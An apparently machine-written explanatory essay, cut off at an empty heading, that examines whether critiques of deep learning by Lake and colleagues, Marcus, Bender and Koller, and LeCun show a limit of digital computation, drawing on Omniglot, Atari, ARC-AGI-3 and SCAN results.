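# Do the critiques of deep learning by Lake, Marcus, Bender and Koller, and LeCun show that digital machines cannot reach general understanding?

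## What did the critics say was missing, and what does "digital" mean?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It became the dominant method for speech and image recognition within a few years of 2012, and today's chatbots are built with it. Between 2016 and 2022, four influential papers argued that the AI methods of their day lacked something a machine would need for understanding or for general intelligence (the ability to learn and solve a wide range of tasks, including new ones, about as well as people do). All the systems they criticized ran on digital computers, which leaves open whether the limitation is specific to those systems or common to all digital machines.

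### The four papers

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) examined deep networks that had begun to match people at recognising objects and playing simple video games. They found that these networks recognised patterns but did not build models of cause and effect. The networks also lacked an infant's basic grasp of physics and of other minds, and people's ability to learn new things quickly by combining familiar parts.

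Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, criticized deep learning as a whole, including its use in vision, speech, games and language. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he listed ten concerns, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor performance in situations unlike the training examples. He concluded that the field must supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach general intelligence.

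In the third paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a language model trained only on text, such as BERT or GPT-2, cannot learn meaning, because meaning relates words to something outside language.

In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning and then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do and how they could reason and plan. He proposed a design built around a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the machine's own actions. In a later conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said language models still could not plan in this way.

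### How the criticised systems learn

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. The first layer receives the input, say the pixels of a handwritten digit, the last one gives the answer ("this is a 2"), and the layers between them turn the one into the other. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with weights that give bad answers. For each example the computer measures the error E between the network's answer and the right one, works out for every weight w how E would change if w changed a little, and then moves w a small step in the direction that makes E smaller:

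new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Backpropagation calculates those slopes, and gradient descent uses them to take the steps. The image network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and other adjustable numbers, and its makers trained it on about a million pictures in roughly a thousand categories. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers, and Marcus warns against reading more into the word.

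Language models apply the same procedure to predicting the next word (strictly, the next piece of text, which may be part of a word). The network processes a stretch of text and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training text contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. A common measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the word that actually followed. The error is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. To write, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

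A large language model (LLM) is a network first trained this way on a great deal of text. Developers now usually train it further, using people's ratings of its answers or example answers written by experts. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it, as LeCun and Manyika discuss. In the third critique, Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text, which describes only the first stage of training a present-day LLM.

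### Digital and analog

Digital computation operates on discrete symbols, such as zeros and ones, and its result does not depend on the exact physical quantities that carry the symbols. In analog computation, physical magnitudes themselves stand for the magnitudes represented. This form of the distinction comes from the philosopher Corey Maley, whose *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) defends it against the more common view that "analog" just means "continuous".

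Maley gives the example of the number twenty-nine, which a digital computer writes in binary as 11101 and holds in five circuit elements, typically at five volts for each 1 and zero volts for the 0. An analog computer holds it in a single element at twenty-nine volts. To add two numbers, the digital machine works digit by digit, as children learn to do on paper, while the analog machine adds one voltage to the other. If a voltage drops by 0.2 volts, the analog number becomes 28.8, but the digital number stays the same because 4.8 volts still counts as a 1.

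Whether a machine is digital or analog depends on how it represents things, not on whether its parts vary continuously. Historical analog computers included a component with rotating hands, like a clock's, whose output jumped between discrete values. Maley still counts that machine as analog, because six volts in it stood for the number six. *Pathways to cellular supremacy in biocomputing* points out that the voltages in a digital circuit vary continuously, and the circuit has to sort them into discrete values. A neural network running on an ordinary computer is a digital computation because each of its weights and activations is a string of bits, even though their graded values can make the network look analog.

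Digital and analog may not be the only kinds of computation. Maley thinks that brains probably compute in the analog way, with one magnitude representing another. For example, a neuron's firing rate can rise with the angle of the elbow. *Situated Neural Representations* defends the view that neural computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analog. If that is right, showing that the brain is not digital would not show that it is analog, and a machine that copied how the brain works might be neither.

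### Four places where a limit can lie

When a critic finds that a system cannot do something, the failure may have any of several causes. A fair way to tell them apart is to ask what would have to change for the system to succeed.

- It may lie in the training data and the objective (the error that training reduces). Then the same network would do better with other data or another objective. Bender and Koller's argument is openly of this sort, since it concerns systems that see nothing but text in training.
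- It may lie in the architecture, the fixed structure of the model: which units connect to which, and what operations the layers perform. Most LLMs share an architecture called the transformer. A limit of this kind calls for a different model, which could run on the same computer. Marcus quotes the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on an example, the convolutional networks used for images, which have built into them that an object stays the same when it slides across the picture, but have nothing of the kind for a new viewpoint, so that the amount of labelled data or of network they need may grow exponentially.
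- It may lie in digital computation itself. In that case every program on every digital computer has the limit, including programs that nobody has written yet, and only a machine of another kind could escape it.
- Or it may lie in machines in general, if the missing thing needs, for instance, a living body. Then an analog computer would be no better off.

(Engineers also speak of the architecture of a chip. That is a matter of hardware, and a change of model architecture leaves it alone.)

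An experiment in which a network fails bears directly on the first two places. A conclusion about the third needs another premise, because the experiment did not vary whether the machine was digital.

### Two senses of "understanding"

Marcus and Bender and Koller both deny that certain systems understand, and they mean different things by it.

Marcus's example is the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The AI company DeepMind trained a network to play it, and a widely shared video claimed that after 240 minutes the system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best technique. Marcus replies that the system had no concept of a wall or a tunnel. He cites a test by researchers at the company Vicarious, who found that a more efficient successor to the system failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an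 extra wall in the middle of the screen. Understanding in this sense is competence that carries over to new cases, and anyone can test for it by making up new cases.

Bender and Koller say the missing piece is a grasp of what words are about. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A system that knew only which words tend to follow which would have e but no way to get to i. It would lack what linguists and philosophers call grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it refers to.

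John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, assumes that a system can have the first without the second: a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rule book. Bender and Koller instead expect a system without grounding to fail a sufficiently sensitive test eventually, so on their account a failure in the second sense should at some point show up as a failure in the first. This makes their claim easier to test than Searle's. Good performance is some evidence against their claim, but not against Searle's, since he thinks even perfect answers would not prove understanding.

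### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguishes three levels at which one can explain any machine that processes information. At the computational level, one asks which problem the machine solves and "why is it appropriate" (Marr, quoted in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*). At the algorithmic level, one asks how the machine represents its input and output and which steps turn the input into the output. The third level is the physical implementation.

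Sorting a list shows the difference. Every sorting program solves the same problem, which is to put a list's items in order. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. On a thousand items, bubble sort may need about half a million comparisons and merge sort fewer than ten thousand, though their outputs are identical. Running bubble sort on a Mac instead of a Lenovo changes only the implementation.

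### Two ways to read the critiques

In November 2025, Campero, Shiller and two colleagues applied these levels to a different question, whether digital AI systems could be conscious. By consciousness they mean subjective experience, such as the feeling of a scraped knee. Their paper, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys fourteen objections to digital consciousness and assigns each a level and a degree. The level is where the supposed obstacle lies, whether in the input-output mapping (level 1), the organisation of the algorithm (level 2) or the physical make-up (level 3). The degree is the strength of the objection. A degree 1 objection counts against the theory that computational organisation determines consciousness, but does not directly rule out a conscious digital system. If a degree 2 objection is correct, the right organisation might suffice, but serious obstacles to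 getting it into a digital system make digital consciousness improbable. If a degree 3 objection is correct, digital consciousness is impossible.

Campero and colleagues do not include the critiques of deep learning among the fourteen. They cite all four papers together in a short passage on arguments that could be classified in more than one way, and they describe two ways of reading them. A reader may take the critiques as grounds for a pessimistic induction, which infers from the failure of past and present approaches that every digital approach will fail. The critiques then amount to a "level 2 degree 2 objection". Or a reader may take them as pointing to some other computational approach that will work, such as a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, or an energy-based model, which scores how well an input and a candidate answer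 fit together and searches for the best fit. On that reading the critiques are "strictly orthogonal" to digital consciousness, or even support it.

"Level 2" fits because the critics complain about how the systems work inside, whatever problem they solve and whatever chips they run on. But the same survey also puts at level 2 the objection that consciousness needs analog processing, so the level does not show whether a limit belongs to one architecture or to all digital computation. The degrees distinguish the two objections more clearly. The analog objection gets degree 3 because, if it is right, no digital program will ever suffice. The induction gets only degree 2 because a run of failures can make the next failure likely but cannot show that success is impossible. So even on the pessimistic reading, the critiques do not establish that general understanding is strictly impossible for digital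 machines.

"Orthogonal" means that the critiques don't bear on whether digital machines can reach general understanding. If a better digital algorithm supplies what present ones lack, the critics have told engineers which program to write and have not shown a limit of digital computers. The critiques could even support the view that such machines can reach general understanding, presumably because knowing how a digital computer could supply what is missing removes one reason for doubt.

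The survey is about digital consciousness, while the four papers are about intelligence, learning and meaning. The papers count as objections to digital consciousness only if we also assume that consciousness depends on whatever the critics found missing, which is a large assumption. We don't need it to choose between the two readings. For general intelligence, or for understanding in either sense, we can ask whether the failures count against everything digital or only against the methods that failed.

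Campero and colleagues say their aim is "not to take a side in the debate". They report that they disagree among themselves about the arguments they survey, and they state both readings as conditionals.

The critics lean towards the second. Lake and colleagues expected that future neural networks might have intuitive physics and causal reasoning, either built in or learned. Marcus described his concerns as limits of deep learning "thus far", and Bender and Koller accepted that language models may become part of a full solution. LeCun is the most definite. He told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. This does not refute the induction, since someone may accept the failures these authors documented and still think their hopes for the next method are misplaced. But the pessimistic conclusion needs more support than a citation of the four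 papers.

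## Can machines learn as quickly, and from as little, as people do?

The critique by Lake and colleagues is the easiest of the four to test, because it sets two concrete tasks and gives figures for both people and machines. People can recognise a new letter after seeing it once and can play an unfamiliar video game passably after a few minutes. The networks of 2016 needed thousands of examples or hundreds of hours of play. Lake and colleagues suspected that people learn faster and from less data because they build models of whatever produced the data. Such a model lets a person explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan.

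### Five ingredients of fast learning

Lake and his colleagues list five ingredients that let people build models quickly. Infants already have two of them, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, which they call "start-up software".

Intuitive physics is a basic grasp of how objects behave. By two months, infants expect an object to keep existing, hold together and move along a smooth path without passing through other things. An adult can look at a Jenga tower and guess whether it will fall, or what would happen if two blocks were glued together or one were replaced with lead. One explanation, which Lake and his colleagues find promising, is that people run a rough simulation in their heads, much like a video game's physics engine. For comparison, they describe PhysNet, a network that Facebook researchers trained to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. It matched people on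 images of real towers, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to learn this one task for towers of two to four cubes.

Intuitive psychology is the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. If one figure heads for a box and a second gets in its way, infants and adults are likely to see the second as hindering the first. But if the box contains something harmful that the first figure doesn't know about, the same movement looks like help. A system that relied on visual cues would need a new exception for every such variation, while an observer who thinks in terms of goals and beliefs can interpret each one.

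Compositionality means making new ideas out of familiar parts. Someone who sees a new kind of two-wheeled vehicle can think of it as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars, all parts they know from scooters and motorcycles.

Causality, in this list, means knowing how the things we see came about. For example, a pen movement causes a handwritten letter, and knowing how to write the letter affects how people later perceive it. The paper illustrates a lack of this knowledge with captions from a network that often named the main objects in a photograph correctly but missed the physical forces or what the people were thinking.

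Learning to learn means using experience from earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. A child who has played other video games will guess at once that a polar bear in a new game is something to avoid. Networks could do a little of this. One that had learned 13 Atari games, with 18.5 hours of play on each, needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that might otherwise have taken four or five million. A million frames is more than four hours of play. Lake and his colleagues had the impression, which they call anecdotal, that people reach those scores in a few minutes.

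### Learning a letter from one example

The first task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with twenty drawings of each. A person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among twenty from the same alphabet, all drawn by a different person. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Before the test, the programs may study 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

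Lake had already written a program for this with Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) treats each character as a short program for drawing it. Small pen movements make up strokes, and relations between strokes fix where they join. Given an image, BPL looks for the drawing programs that best explain it, using Bayes' rule:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

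The first factor on the right measures how well the program would reproduce the image. The second measures how plausible the program is as a way of drawing any character, and BPL learns part of this from the background alphabets. One example can be enough because the second factor rules out most of the strange shapes that would also fit it.

In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed what others had done with the dataset in the three years since its release. They also retrained one of the leading methods, the prototypical network, on the original task. This method uses meta-learning, in which a network is trained on a long series of small one-example problems so that it gets better at that kind of problem and not just at one set of characters.

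| Learner | Errors with 30 background alphabets | Errors with 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | (not applicable) |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0% and 4.3% (two selections) |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

The right-hand column matters most for learning from little, because most people know only one or a few alphabets. When the background set shrank from thirty alphabets to five, BPL hardly got worse, while the meta-learning network's errors more than doubled.

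Published results often looked much better than this because researchers had made the task easier. They rotated characters by 90 degrees to give the networks four times as many to study, and they drew the twenty candidates from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. On that version, the prototypical network's error fell to 4.0%. One network beat people on the harder, same-alphabet version, with an error rate of 1.5%, but only after training on rotated and randomly distorted characters. These differences explain why two later verdicts seem to conflict. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) cites the view that networks had not solved the challenge without heavy use of such extra data. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) called recent methods almost perfect on Omniglot, but most of the published work had addressed the easier version.

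Recognition is also only one of five Omniglot tasks. The others are to break a character into its strokes, to draw new examples of it, to invent a character that fits a given alphabet, and to invent one freely. The researchers asked judges to tell the machine's work from people's, so 50% correct is the ideal result for the program. Judges were right 52% of the time about BPL's new examples, 49% about its invented letters for a given alphabet, and 59% when they watched how it broke a character into strokes. By 2019 no other algorithm had attempted all five tasks.

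However, BPL's programmers built in much of its information about strokes and trained it on recordings of people drawing, while the networks were trained only on finished images. Its lead over the networks therefore does not come from a better learning rule alone. Still, BPL is an ordinary digital program, and it learned new letters from one example about as accurately as people do, so the networks' weaker performance on this task was not due to running on digital computers.

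### Frostbite

The second task is an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and other hazards, and must get inside before time runs out. The machine player was DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which also learned Breakout. DQN learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future score to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. It learns only from the pixels and the score, and it builds no separate model of how the game works.

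DeepMind trained the DQN on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 924 hours of play. The professional gamer it competed against had practised each game for about two hours. With almost 500 times as much experience, the DQN reached less than 10% of the professional's level at Frostbite. The DQN reached human level or better on 29 of the 49 games DeepMind tried, but Frostbite is one of the games that require planning several steps ahead. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score on Frostbite, but they also needed long training. After two hours, the 83% version scored below 3.5%, not far above the 1.5% that random play achieves. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231.

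Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of the paper's authors, then played the game after each watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes. The professional had averaged 4,335 points. Ullman scored 7,810 after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. This is thin evidence, because both players had thought hard about the game and their single sessions are being compared with an average of thirty. The 96% also rises to 172% when the test games start in a less demanding way. But these problems make little difference when people practiced for minutes and the machine for hundreds of hours.

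Lake and colleagues found it more telling that people can use what they have learned flexibly. Someone who knows Frostbite can, if asked, immediately switch to getting the lowest possible score, collecting as many fish as they can, or dying as fast as possible. The DQN would need retraining, because its Q values combine the rules of the game with one particular goal. A player who has a separate model of the rules can use it to plan for a new goal.

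Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a program along these lines, EMPA, and described it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA forms a theory of each game, explores to improve the theory, and plans with it. The researchers compared it with people and with two descendants of the DQN on 90 games. EMPA learned about as efficiently as people on most of them, while the two networks were orders of magnitude slower. The researchers put the potential gain from human-like abilities at a thousandfold, but noted that the networks weren't designed to learn quickly and that EMPA's success covers a limited class of games.

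Other researchers did design networks to learn quickly. EfficientZero (2021) and Bigger, Better, Faster (2023) each learn an Atari game from about two hours of play, and both report average scores around the human reference level. So not every deep network starts as slowly as the DQN, although a network with a good average can still do poorly on some games.

### Could a network acquire the ingredients?

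Programmers gave BPL and EMPA their ingredients, but Lake and colleagues allowed that networks might learn such ingredients too. They tried to understand the "software" of intelligence before its "hardware", and every ingredient on their list is a kind of representation or a way of using one. They wrote that compositionality, causality and learning to learn "can be incorporated into deep learning systems". They took no firm position on whether infants are born with the start-up software or learn it very early.

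Lake and his colleagues doubted that more data would be enough. They sympathised with some researchers' hope that ordinary training, given enough data, sufficiently rich tasks and enough computing power, would produce what evolution has given people, but were "not sure it is a realistic" hope. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure stays fixed, whereas evolution changed the structure of the brain over millions of years. In AI, human researchers do the searching for better structures. Training a fixed network might therefore never produce the right representations, however much data it had.

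This is an argument about a training method and an architecture. As remedies, the authors suggest building the ingredients in or letting an algorithm search over network structures as well as weights, and a digital computer can do both.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

The large models of the following decade tested the hope about data. The current test most like the Frostbite task is a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and carry out a plan. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and relied only on what they call core knowledge: objects, simple geometry,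 simple physics, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. This core knowledge is very close to the start-up software described in 2016.

The score compares how many actions a model and a person need. For each level that the model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero, later levels count for more, and the rules cap the credit for doing better than the baseline. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

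To measure human performance, the foundation paid members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game without instructions. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that, for each game, at least two of the ten finished every level, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in how people read these scores, but its estimate fits the way the foundation selected the games.

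Frontier models at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best launch score of 0.37%, when the human baseline was the second-best of the ten players. The foundation's April revision uses a baseline nearer the middle of those who completed a level, and gives the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

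### Why 99.9% is a different measurement

The same page also lists a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes each frame of the game to the model and sends the model's move back. With the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

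The choice of harness has a large effect on scores. When OpenAI investigated Sol's poor results in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra gains even more from the change. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scores 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

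Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models were tested under different conditions. TNW traced the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted making it too. The fair comparison for progress since March is between 0.50% and 62.7%.

The case for the Standard harness is weaker when comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rules out tools "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings open to every customer. By that standard, the Provider Adapter result counts. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. This result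 contradicts ARC Prize's expectation before launch that even a model that solved these games would need far more exploration than a person.

As it played, Astra also wrote compact notes on where objects were, which rules governed them and what to do next. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms in the game. Rules that the player can combine and plan with are roughly what Lake and colleagues meant by a model, which the critics said was missing. Under the Standard harness, these notes are also the only thoughts Astra can carry forward, so they help determine how it plays.

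A high score can reflect practice as well as quick learning, because a developer can train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used their colour code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones, which helps against memorising but less against general practice at puzzle games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of such games, and The Decoder reports that its improvement over an earlier Claude model was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the earlier model. Ning's result is about Opus 5 and may not carry over to Astra. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic, with fixed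 goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### The experience that came before

In 2016 the usual objection to comparing learning speeds was that it was unfair to the machines, because people come to a new game with years of other experience and the DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed that people start with more, and replied that they wanted machines to have this richer starting point.

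Today the comparison unfairly favors machines. A large language model starts a new game after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for that training or for the computing used to play. Astra's runs on the 55 games of the semi-private set cost between about $19,000 and $26,000 at its best settings, or roughly $340 to $470 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

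Astra can pick up a new game of this kind in fewer moves than most people, but once its pretraining is counted, it needed far more experience than a person does to become that quick a learner. Lake and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had learned from 100 million games or more before it played the champion Lee Sedol, who had probably played about 50,000 in his life. Omniglot shows the same gap under controlled conditions, since the networks there fell furthest behind when they had only five alphabets to train on.

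Some deep-learning researchers answer that evolution gave people a vast pretraining of their own. If evolution counts as training, the gap may be much smaller or may even disappear. But there is no agreed way to convert millions of years of selection into hours of play or pages of text, and a child does not have to live through any of it. An engineer who wants a machine to learn from what a child sees and hears still has to get the start-up knowledge from somewhere. BPL and EMPA show that a digital program can learn without an enormous training set if a programmer supplies the right knowledge, though only for letters and simple games. A system with Astra's range that needed as little total experience as a child would answer what is left of the 2016 critique.

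## Can neural networks learn rules that hold beyond their training data?

Lake and colleagues asked how much experience a machine needs, while Marcus asked how a network handles cases unlike anything in its training, however much training it has had. In 2018 he argued that networks tend to fail on such cases, citing the same failure in experiments he had run on small networks in 1997.

### Ten limits, mostly from one source

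Marcus lists ten limits of deep learning, including that networks need a great deal of data, carry little of what they learn over to new situations, and work best in a world that stays the same. He expected networks that predict stock prices to end up like Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, did well at first, and then missed the 2013 peak.

Networks also had no natural way to represent phrases inside phrases, struggled to infer what a text leaves unstated, made little use of existing knowledge such as Newton's laws, and could not inherently tell causes from correlations. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words, but only the second means that John would leave Mary. A system that misses this difference can't work out what is likely to happen next.

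The remaining three are engineering complaints that networks are opaque, hard to trust fully and hard to build reliable products from. One captioning system mistook a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator.

All but one of Marcus's ten headings, the one about a stable world, contain the words "thus far". Marcus also writes that nothing is wrong with the mathematics of deep learning, and that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything else. Some readers have dropped these qualifications. Tsimenidis (2020) writes in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a discussion of Marcus's paper, that when networks have to extrapolate "their failure is absolute".

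Marcus thinks many of the ten have the same cause. A network can interpolate, or handle new cases that lie between the examples it has seen. It has trouble extrapolating to cases outside the region those examples cover, which he calls the training space. He first made this argument in papers from 1998 and in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and he illustrates it mainly with a task that looks trivial.

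### Copying odd numbers

The task is to copy a number. The network receives it in binary, with one input unit for each digit, and has to switch on the matching output units. Marcus trained three-layer networks on even numbers only and then tested them on odd ones as well. With four digits, it looks like this:

| Number | Input | Seen in training? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0010 | yes | 0010 |
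| 12 | 1100 | yes | 1100 |
| 14 | 1110 | no | 1110 (correct) |
| 15 | 1111 | no | 1110 (wrong: this is 14) |

With every setting Marcus tried, the networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but failed on the odd ones. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference, nor did earlier training on odd numbers in another context.

The training procedure explains why. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the right answer for the last output unit is 0 in every training example. This unit's output is

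y = σ(b + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …)

where the h's are the activities of the hidden units, the v's are the weights on their connections, b is an adjustable constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the right answer is 0 and the error is E = −log(1 − y), the slopes are

∂E/∂b = y and ∂E/∂vⱼ = y × hⱼ

With hidden activities between 0 and 1, neither slope is ever negative. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each example either lowers b and the weights or leaves them unchanged, and y falls towards 0. An example ending in 1 would raise them, but the training set has none. The last input unit is also off in every example. The slope for each of its connections has its activity as a factor, so the slope is always 0 and those weights keep their random starting values. When the network is given 15, the last input unit turns on for the first time, but training has not linked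 it to the last output, which stays near 0.

The network's answer is arguably not a mistake, because "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit the even numbers in the training data equally well. People favour the first rule because they expect one rule to cover all the digits. An engineer can build in the same expectation by using one set of weights for every position, so that whatever the network learns about the first three digits also applies to the fourth. Convolutional networks do this for positions in a picture. Marcus agrees that convolution solves this class of problem but denies that it's a general solution. Even so, changing the architecture fixes the copying network without changing the computer it runs on.

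### What a variable does

Marcus's general solution is an operation over variables, which he explained for general readers in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Algebra has variables (x, y), operations (plus, minus) and bindings, which assign a value to a variable for a calculation. If x = y + 2, we can bind y to 12, add 2 and get 14. The procedure works for any number, including numbers nobody has tried. The simplest case is copying, where a program binds x to the input and returns x. It gets 15 right even if it has never been given an odd number, because the instruction is the same for every number.

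Marcus distinguished having symbols from processing them algebraically. He granted that networks may have symbols of a sort. A language model, for example, turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, much as the code 01000001 represents the letter A in a computer. But he doubted that networks had algebraic operations, which apply to whatever value a variable holds.

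Variable binding is harder to arrange in a brain or a neural network than in a program, because the variables and values are patterns of activity. In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, Hummel and Heaton (2025) argue that the system must make and undo bindings as needed, and that the parts must stay the same when it combines them. For example, the same neurons must represent "larger than" whether the system is comparing a lion with a monkey or $2,000 with $1,000. One proposal is that the neurons for a variable and its value fire in time with each other, so "lion" fires in step with "larger" and "monkey" in step with "smaller".

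Hummel and Heaton think variable binding is necessary for symbolic thought but not sufficient. A cat in a strange house knows at once which surfaces it can walk on, which suggests that it can apply a general category to new objects, but it can't do algebra. They think symbolic thought also needs relations with more than one variable, such as "x fits inside y", and a way to match one set of relations to another. So finding variable binding inside a network would answer Marcus's objection about rules, but the network might still lack much of what symbolic thought requires.

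Practically all software binds values to variables, so a network's inability to do this can't be due to a limit of digital computation. The open question is whether a network can learn to do it through training. Marcus suspected that the field would have to combine networks with symbolic programs.

### "Jump twice"

The copying experiment was twenty years old in 2018, so Marcus cited a more recent experiment by Lake, a fellow critic, as evidence that newer networks had the same problem. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary. These networks were then the best at machine translation. They were tested for systematic generalisation, which means applying a learned rule to new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands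 "dax twice".

Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP four times over. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent network and held back different commands for the test:

| Commands held back for the test | Best score |
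|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combination with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combination with other words | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks were trained on many examples of "jump" on its own, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. They almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly, although anyone who had worked out what "twice" means from "walk twice" could do it. They did better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP only ever appeared by itself, so, as with the last binary digit, the training examples gave the networks no direct evidence of it behaving any other way.

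More examples helped, but only gradually. After 8 different combinations with "jump", the best network handled 38.3% of the rest, and after 32 it handled 88.4%. A learner that had grasped the rule should need hardly any. The mistakes were odd too. One network got "jump right and turn left twice" right and "jump right and turn left" wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked the ability to extract rules such as

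translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

where x is a variable that can stand for any command.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up study used only rearrangements of words that the networks had already seen together, such as "jump around right", and still found that they did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors weren't systematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a large improvement from changing a recurrent network's architecture to handle word order and word meaning separately. By then there was good evidence that architecture affected generalisation, but little evidence about the effect of training, because everyone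 had trained their networks in much the same way.

### Practice at combining

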